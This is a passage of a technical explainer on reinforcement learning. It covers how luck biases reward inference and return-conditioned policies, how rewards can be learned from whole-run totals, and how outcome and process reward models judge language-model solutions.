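With the causal model, an observer who knows that the safe option is worth 6 correctly infers a prize of 10. If the observer knows neither value, the choices show only that the safe option is worth 1 more than half the prize. The observer then needs to see the agent choose at different odds. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, an agent with the true values would gamble 88 per cent of the time, while one that didn't care about the prize would gamble 27 per cent of the time.

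### Inference that lets the agent influence its luck

The same problem arises when researchers use probabilistic inference to choose an agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a method that adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, recording whether the step was "optimal". The probability that a step was optimal is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. The method assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

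We can subtract 10 from every return in the example to keep exp(r) at or below 1. The probability of "yes" is then 0.018 for playing safe, 1 for winning and 0.00005 for losing. If the agent was equally likely to choose either option beforehand, a "yes" makes it 96 per cent likely that it gambled. A "yes" after a gamble also makes it almost certain that the agent won. The calculation has changed the odds of winning the gamble as well as the probability that the agent chose it.

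In the equations for action values, this appears as an optimistic average over the next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

For the gamble, the second term is 9.31 instead of 5. Levine describes this as letting the agent control its environment but penalising it for departing from the true probabilities. Here the agent raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to nearly 1 and incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. An agent that plans this way may take extreme risks because it assumes it can avoid the bad outcomes.

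Levine solves this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting the inference change only the policy. The term log E[exp V(s′)] then becomes the ordinary average E[V(s′)], which recovers the soft Bellman equations of the causal model. The two terms are identical in deterministic environments, so tests there can't reveal the problem.

### Policies that imitate lucky runs

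Some methods avoid estimating action values. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is trained on recorded runs to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the return that followed. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return and the system takes the actions it predicts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when results depend on luck, this method is over-optimistic in the same way Levine describes. In our example, every recorded run with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a policy asked for 10 always gambles and gets 5 on average, whereas a policy asked for 6 plays safe and gets 6.

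*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated this with a task that has three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In data from random choices, a third of the runs that earned 1 used this gamble and the rest used the safe action. A policy trained to reproduce those runs averages (−2.5 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ −0.17 when asked for 1. More data would only make it reproduce the same mixture more exactly.

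Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run achieved it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did, given the run so far. A return of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the agent won. Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. Training rewards it when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the cluster helps a second network to predict the environment's next state.
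2. The method calculates the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In our example, winning and losing gambles would share a cluster with an average of 5, and safe choices would form another with an average of 6. A user who asked for the highest available average would get the safe choice.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a nearly optimal player, and half from one that always played in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. In a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player earns 1 for making a tile of 128. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1, at the best target setting.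 Conservative Q-Learning estimates action values cautiously from recorded data.

| Task | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.8 for Connect Four is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues also write that this method could not exceed 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did better whichever figure is right. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to 5 million steps didn't improve the policy conditioned on returns. ESPER's performance also matched the requested average more closely, so a user could choose a target without testing it first. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the clustering turns out.

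### Separating choices from chance

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) identified two other weaknesses in ESPER. It doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves, and when two very different kinds of behaviour have the same average return, the policy mixes them. They also found an error in the original proof, which Paster and colleagues corrected. The guarantee requires a policy that remembers the whole run, not just the current state.

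Yang and colleagues' method learns a summary of each run's future that helps predict the agent's actions. The summary must add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the run so far and the latest action provide. It can therefore record that the agent will gamble, but not that the agent will win. The method estimates the average return for many possible summaries and follows the one with the highest estimate.

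Yang and colleagues tested their method on a choice between two options, where one pays 1 with probability 1 − p and the other pays 1 with probability p. For p = 0.1, the better option pays 90 per cent of the time, but the recorded agent chose it only 10 per cent of the time. The recorded successes are then split equally between the options, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, so a policy that imitates successes picks each option half the time. Yang and colleagues' method nearly always found the better option. It also had a clear advantage in a game about crossing slippery ice when the recorded runs were poor, but not when they were close to expert play.

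Imitating successes still raised the success rate in this test, from the recorded agent's 18 per cent to 50 per cent. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating successful runs never lowers the success rate. But the improvement can be tiny. If two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally often, imitation closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

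The guarantee applies to whatever counts as success, which may differ from a high average return. Suppose one agent plays safe as often as it gambles, and a second agent learns by copying the runs that someone kept.

| Runs kept | Safe choices among them | Average return of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 5.5 |
| Each with probability return/10 | 55% | 5.55 |
| Returns above 5 | 67% | 5.67 |
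| Returns above 8 | 0% | 5.0 |

In the second row, a run's chance of counting as a success is proportional to its return, a rule that Russo recommends for theoretical analysis. A higher success rate therefore always means a higher average return. A threshold can work better, as in the third row, but a high threshold favours volatile options. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 99 volatile options that averaged 0.5 and one reliable option that averaged 0.9.

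*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that conditioning on returns finds optimal policies only under strong assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment. Text generation satisfies that last assumption, as Russo points out, so a language model's successful answers contain no lucky transitions that a model imitating them couldn't reproduce.

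Keeping only successful outcomes in the data also distorts inferred rewards. If our cautious agent's losing gambles are missing, it appears to play safe 84 per cent of the time instead of 73, and even an observer with the causal model would infer a prize of 8.6 instead of 10. If only returns above 8 remain, the agent appears to always gamble.

### When luck biases score regression

Luck doesn't bias score regression if the judge scores what actually happened and the features record it. Suppose playing safe, winning and losing have separate features and receive exact scores of 6, 10 and 0. The regression then gives the correct weights however often the agent happened to win, because it fits each score to the result that was scored and doesn't depend on why that result occurred.

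If the features record only whether the agent gambled, the regression estimates the gamble's average score. The estimate approaches 5 as gambles accumulate, but individual scores vary so much that reducing its standard error to 0.5 takes about 100 gambles. The estimate also applies only if the odds stay the same, because 5 is not the reward for either winning or losing.

Unrecorded luck causes a bias when it affects the choice as well as the result. Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss 0, and the chance of winning is 80 per cent on half of the days and 20 per cent on the rest. The agent can tell which days are good and gambles only on those, but the record doesn't show which days they were. Its gambles average 8, so an observer might recommend gambling every day, which would average only 5.

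Keeping only successful runs can bias the regression too. If the features record only the choice and all the losing runs are missing, gambling appears to be worth 10. Also recording whether the gamble won corrects this when scores are exact, although the data still contain no evidence of how bad losing is. With noisy scores, the bias can remain. Suppose the judge adds or subtracts 3 at random and someone keeps only scores above 8. The remaining scores are 9 for playing safe and 13 for winning, both 3 too high.

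### Modelling choices given beliefs

The practical rule is to model each choice using what the agent believed when it made it, and to treat the result as a random draw from what that choice made likely. For a trajectory, this means

P(τ | R) = P(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R, beliefs) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward R affects only the policy π. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when the observer compares rewards. Good or bad luck therefore isn't evidence of what the agent wanted. Results still matter if they change what the agent believes or which choices it faces next. They can also show that the observer has the odds wrong. At even odds, the chance of ten wins in a row is 1 in 1,024, so an agent with that record may know something the observer doesn't.

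An agent's beliefs may differ from the true odds. If the agent thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the gamble seems worth 7, and the agent will gamble 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true odds will infer a prize of 14, because only that prize would make a gamble with even odds worth 7.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates such beliefs from tasks where the reward is known, then uses them to infer the reward in new tasks. The method uses the soft Bellman equations with the transition probabilities the person believes in instead of the real ones. In a simulated grid world, causal entropy IRL learned the wrong reward when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, and an accurate one when it used the estimated beliefs. In a study with 12 people playing a lunar landing game, the estimated beliefs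 explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

Estimating beliefs can bring back the original error. An observer who knows only one task can explain a person's actions by supposing that the person expected every action to lead to the best possible state. Reddy and colleagues therefore either require one set of beliefs to explain the person's actions across several tasks, or allow only beliefs about next states that the person could actually reach.

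## What one final score can teach about individual steps

When a judge gives a run of H steps a single score, the observer has to work out how much each step contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Score regression solves it for the three routes because there are only three weights to find, one each for road, mud and goal. If every state and action can have its own reward, there are many more unknowns.

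Most research on this problem adds up rewards without discounting, so the true scores for routes A, B and C are 7, 5 and 4. Route A's score would also be 7 if each of its four steps had a reward of 1.75. To tell these rewards from the true ones, the observer needs scores for other runs that share some of route A's steps.

### Learning rewards from totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that goes through K episodes of H steps each. After each episode it knows which states and actions it visited and the total reward, but not the reward for any one step. With S states and A actions, there are SA unknown rewards. The estimate is the score-regression formula with a small constant λ added:

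r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀv

where v lists the totals and each row of D counts how often the agent took each action in each state during one episode. The constant makes the formula work before the episodes determine every reward. If two steps occur together under every policy, no amount of data can separate their rewards, but the agent doesn't need to separate them because it can never collect one without the other.

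The agent also has to decide what to try next. One method is optimism, which picks the policy whose value could be highest given the data, but this optimisation problem is hard in general. Thompson sampling, which is faster, adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where data are scarce, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones.

Efroni and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total value the agent loses over the K episodes compared with the best policy. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

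| Feedback and method | Regret | With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after every step, best possible | √(SA) · H√K | 63√K |
| Totals, known transitions, optimism | SA · H√K | 400√K |
| Totals, known transitions, Thompson sampling | (SA)^{3/2} · H√K | 2,530√K |
| Totals, unknown transitions, Thompson sampling | S²A^{3/2} · H^{3/2}√K | 25,300√K |

The first row allows for unknown transitions, so it should be compared with the last row, where the regret is 400 times larger. Taken literally, this would mean that reaching the same average loss takes 160,000 times as many episodes. Having only totals probably makes less difference than that, because the last three rows are upper limits for particular algorithms. Thompson sampling alone accounts for a factor of √(SA), about 6 here, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the rest.

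### Return decomposition

A table of rewards is impractical for a robot with continuous joint positions. Return decomposition uses a neural network R̂ instead and trains it to minimise the average of

(R(τ) − Σₜ R̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where R(τ) is the score for the whole run. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use R̂ as a reward for every step.

For long runs, each evaluation of this formula is expensive. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, pick k of the H steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply by H/k. This gives the right total on average, but the random choice of steps adds an extra term to the loss:

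H² · Var(R̂) · (1/k) · (1 − (k − 1)/(H − 1))

Var(R̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within the run, so the method favours rewards that change little from step to step. With k = 2 on route A's four states, for example, the true rewards give a predicted total of −4 from two stretches of road and 18 from one stretch and the goal. Both miss the true total of 7 by 11, so the true rewards have an average squared error of 121, while equal rewards of 1.75 have an error of zero. Other routes would provide evidence against equal rewards, but the variance penalty would still pull the estimate towards them.

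Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots in runs of up to 1,000 steps, with k = 64. They added up the usual step rewards and gave the agent only the total at the end. Their method generally learned faster than four earlier methods and produced better policies. Removing the variance penalty made the results worse in most tasks.

There are far fewer scores than steps, so many reward functions fit the scores, and some of them are useless for training. The penalty favours those whose rewards change smoothly from step to step. This assumption suits a running robot, which makes a little progress at every step, better than it suits the traveller, whose only positive reward comes on arrival.

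### When totals are almost as good as step rewards

An estimated reward can match the scores of past runs and still give a new policy the wrong score. If the estimate is 5 too high for one step and 5 too low for the next, the errors cancel in every run that contains both steps. But a policy that takes only the first of these steps will get a score that is 5 too high.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, limit how much harm this can do. The observer has n runs from some policy π₀, each with its exact total, and picks the reward function that fits best:

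r̂ = argmin_{r ∈ ℛ} Σᵢ (r(τᵢ) − Rᵢ)²

Here r(τᵢ) is the total that r predicts for run i, Rᵢ is the actual total, and ℛ is a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Totals lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of any policy π differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^{3/2} · √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

C measures coverage. Each combination of step, state and action has a ratio, which is the probability that π reaches it divided by the probability that π₀ does, and C is the largest of these ratios. If, at a given step, π is in a certain state and takes a certain action half the time, and π₀ does so 5 per cent of the time, C is at least 10.

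A simpler argument would use the same ratio for whole trajectories, but that ratio can be enormous. Suppose each step offers two actions, neither of which affects the next state. If π₀ picks at random and π always picks the first action, C is 2, but the ratio for whole trajectories is 2^H. The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to 2H³ under the new bound and to 2^H under the simpler one. For 10 steps, these expressions equal 2,000 and 1,024, so the new bound doesn't help. For 20 steps they equal 16,000 and about a million, and for 50 steps 250,000 and about 10¹⁵.

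The scores of a few trajectories can be enough to work out the scores of the rest. Suppose a traveller enters a village by the north or south road and leaves by the east or west road. A judge gives 6 for north then east, 3 for north then west, and 4 for south then east. The reward for leaving by the west road doesn't depend on how the traveller reached the village, so leaving by the west road instead of the east lowers the score by 3 points in either case. South then west must therefore score 1, even though nobody has taken that route. Ten such choices in a row allow 1,024 routes, but 11 well-chosen exact scores determine the score of every one.

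The same reasoning limits the errors in the estimate. If the estimate reproduces every total, the error it has accumulated by the village must be the same by either road, since the same onward roads have to cancel it. The only errors left are then potential shaping, as with exact scores for whole runs, and they don't affect the predicted total for any policy that the data cover. Jia and colleagues prove that something similar holds when the fit is only approximate. The accumulated error can't vary much in states that π₀ visits often, and good coverage means that π seldom visits other states.

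An observer can therefore use half the runs to estimate the reward, fill in the step rewards in the other half, and give the result to any algorithm that learns from recorded runs. The coverage condition then applies to every policy the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also analyse a cautious algorithm that picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across all the models that fit the data. This algorithm requires good coverage only of the best policy.

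Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that are powers of H, the number of steps. Without the assumption that totals lie between 0 and 1, the cautious algorithm's guarantee requires H³ times as many runs as the guarantee for a similar algorithm with step rewards. For 20 steps, that is 8,000 times as many. The researchers leave open whether a better analysis would reduce this factor.

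### Turning success rates into step rewards

If the observer can restart the task from any point, there is a more direct way to score a step. The observer takes the step, lets some policy μ finish the task several times, and averages the results. This estimates the Q-function Q^μ(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards. V^μ(s) is the expected total from following μ straight away, and the advantage is the difference:

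A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage works as a step reward. Writing Q^μ as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state gives

A^μ(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V^μ(s′)] − V^μ(s)

which is the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is V^μ. A policy's expected total advantage is therefore its true value minus μ's value, and the best policy stays the best, however bad μ is. A bad μ may still make the advantages uninformative. If μ never succeeds from anywhere, they are zero until the step that finishes the task, and the agent is back to a single final reward.

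The Q-function doesn't have this property because it counts later rewards again at every step. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent makes two choices. The first leads to room b or room c. The second earns 1 or 0 in room b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in room c. The policy μ goes to b and always makes the worse second choice.

| Path | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
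| Room b, better choice | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c, better choice | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to room c and loses 1/3. The same thing happens if we use each state's true value as its reward in the three-route example. Route A then gets 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34, B gets 5 + 10 = 15 and C gets 4 + 5 + 10 = 19. Route C overtakes B because it takes longer, so its sum counts the goal three times instead of twice.

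This problem doesn't affect a choice between actions in the same state. The advantage subtracts the same V^μ(s) from each action's value, so both measures rank the actions identically.

### Learning from totals while exploring

The bound of Jia and colleagues applies to data that someone has already collected. An agent that gathers its own data can go and look for missing evidence, but it first has to work out what is missing. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that gets within ε of the best policy after about

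C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithms. Here d is roughly the number of parameters in the candidate reward and value functions. C_cov is the coverage that the best possible data set would provide for all the policies under consideration. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs fewer episodes by a factor of only about H.

In each round, the agent runs once for each h from 1 to H, following its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Since the later steps always come from the same policy, differences between the total scores are more informative about the earlier steps.

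Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which totals are vastly less informative than step rewards. The agent first picks a direction a in d-dimensional space from a long list, one of which is a hidden target v. The closeness a·v is 1 for the target and at most b for every other direction on the list. On average, the rewards are

first step: (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)) / 3

second step: (1 − a·v) / 3

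An agent that sees the reward for each step can find the target in about d²/ε² episodes, because the second reward falls steadily as the direction gets closer to the target. But a·v cancels out of the total, which averages 2/3 for every wrong direction and only slightly more for the right one. With b = 2/3, the total for the target is 7/9. An agent that sees only totals has to try the listed directions one by one, and with this b there can be about 640 million of them when d is 100.

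This doesn't contradict the two positive results, because both depend on coverage. No data set can cover a list of N directions well, since at least one must appear in at most 1/N of the runs. C and C_cov are therefore at least N, and both bounds also require an exponential number of runs. Step rewards make the problem easy because their simple form lets the agent learn about one direction from another. Adding the rewards together removes the linear part that made this possible. The traveller's problem is different because a sum of linear rewards is still linear in the same weights.

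Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that it can be a mistake to fit a reward first and optimise afterwards. In their example, only the choice at the second step matters, and two reward functions are possible:

| | First step | Second step, option 1 | Second step, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Option 2 gives a total of 0.39 under both rewards, so an agent that has tried only option 2 may settle on the wrong reward, which makes option 2 look best. It then never tries option 1, where a total of 0.40 instead of the expected 0.38 would reveal the error. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but it continues forever.

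Their own algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and value functions together and favouring pairs that predict a higher return. The true reward fits the same data and predicts a return of 0.40, so with enough data the agent tries option 1. Jia and colleagues' method also fits the reward first, but it assumes the recorded runs already include both options.

### Reward models for answers and for steps

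Language models that write out their solutions to problems produce many steps and one final answer, which is often easy to check. An outcome reward model learns to score complete solutions, usually from labels for whether the answer was right. A process reward model scores each step.

The theory is less reassuring for language models than for robots. If every token is an action and the state is the whole text so far, no two complete texts end in the same state. As Jia and colleagues point out, covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole texts, so the exponential saving disappears. Scores for some texts can help with others only if the reward model captures what they have in common.

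Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 study as evidence that step-level feedback works better than checking outcomes alone. Such results led developers to invest heavily in step labels, even though human-written labels are expensive.

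A later comparison found a small advantage for process reward models trained on another language model's judgement of each step. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) had three language models write between 128 and 512 solutions to each problem from three sets of mathematics problems, and used reward models to pick the best one. The chosen answers were right 58.9, 64.7 and 50.3 per cent of the time on average with outcome reward models, and 59.9, 66.3 and 51.5 per cent with process reward models.

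### Step judgements from outcome labels

Fan and colleagues' method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), labels the steps of a solution without training on step labels. A language model receives a problem and someone else's solution, divided into steps. It reasons in writing, then marks each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps.

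For each solution, the model writes several such reviews, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each review's reward. If six of eight reviews predict the outcome correctly, those six get 0.25 each and the other two get −0.75. The algorithm makes every token in a review more or less likely according to that review's result. Reviews that find the actual mistake should predict the outcome correctly more often, so training should make careful checking more common.

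Fan and colleagues trained models on 3,200 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. All but the last three rows use versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, no extra training | None | 63.8 |
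| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| SCAN | Success rates of continuations | 61.7 |
| TIPS, instruct version | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Thinking version, no extra training | None | 60.3 |
| TIPS, thinking version | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Success rates and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

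ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV also learn step scores from outcomes but without written reasoning, and did worse than the untrained model. When Fan and colleagues removed the reasoning from TIPS, training raised the score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better mathematics alone doesn't explain the gain, since training the instruct version to solve problems left its ProcessBench score at 62.8.

Fan and colleagues explain the results with a bound from information theory:

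I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information in the written reasoning Z about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model represents before it starts reasoning, R. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome D, H_b(P_e) is the binary entropy of the model's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome once the step labels are also known. If right and wrong answers are equally likely at first, the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and H(D | Y, R) is 0.2 bits, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits.

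The bound can't explain how the model finds which step is wrong. The outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right-hand side is at most 1 bit, while identifying one of ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. Reasoning that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy the bound, because the verdict is information about whether the steps are valid.

More likely, the model could already check mathematics, and the training made it do so more carefully. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. A version of it that had first been trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions improved at both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned a shortcut for judging whether a solution was wrong without checking each step.

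The step labels are also far from perfect. Two annotators checked the instruct version's reviews of 60 solutions and found that it had identified the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those. In tests with AI agents that used tools, TIPS raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent may fail because it didn't do enough, without any single step being wrong, so the outcome provides less evidence about each step.

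### Rewards or predictions of success

A common way to label steps automatically is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it gets the right answer. Chen, He and colleagues point out that a model trained on these labels predicts future success, so it is a value model. Its scores estimate the Q-function of whichever model wrote the continuations.

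The predicted chance of success after a step may not show whether the step itself is correct. Success can be unlikely after a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard, or likely after a wrong one if the model usually corrects the mistake. The labels also change with the model that finishes the solution, because a better model recovers from more mistakes.

We can turn these predictions into valid step rewards by taking the changes between them. Suppose a model's predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the start, then 0.8, 0.4 and 1 after the first, second and third steps. The changes are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 0.5, the final result minus the initial chance. The −0.4 shows that the second step made success less likely. RUDDER, an earlier method that Ren and colleagues compared with their own, also scores each step by the change in the predicted return.

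The prediction of success is itself useful for choosing which of several unfinished solutions to continue. Chen, He and colleagues trained one model to give each step both a correctness score and a success prediction, then added the two with a weight on the prediction. In an error-finding test, a model that judged only correctness did better on early steps and one that predicted only success did better on later steps, but the combined model beat both throughout. It also raised the accuracy of the chosen answers in their main comparison to 61.0, 68.3 and 54.1 per cent.

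TIPS labels each step by whether it is correct, so its labels are neither rewards nor predictions of success. Adding them up would favour solutions with many trivial steps. To pick the best of eight solutions, Fan and colleagues first discard those whose answers the model classifies as wrong, then choose the one with the highest average step label. With the thinking version, this gave the right answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent before training. Training made the model much better at finding mistakes but had little effect on the choice of answer.
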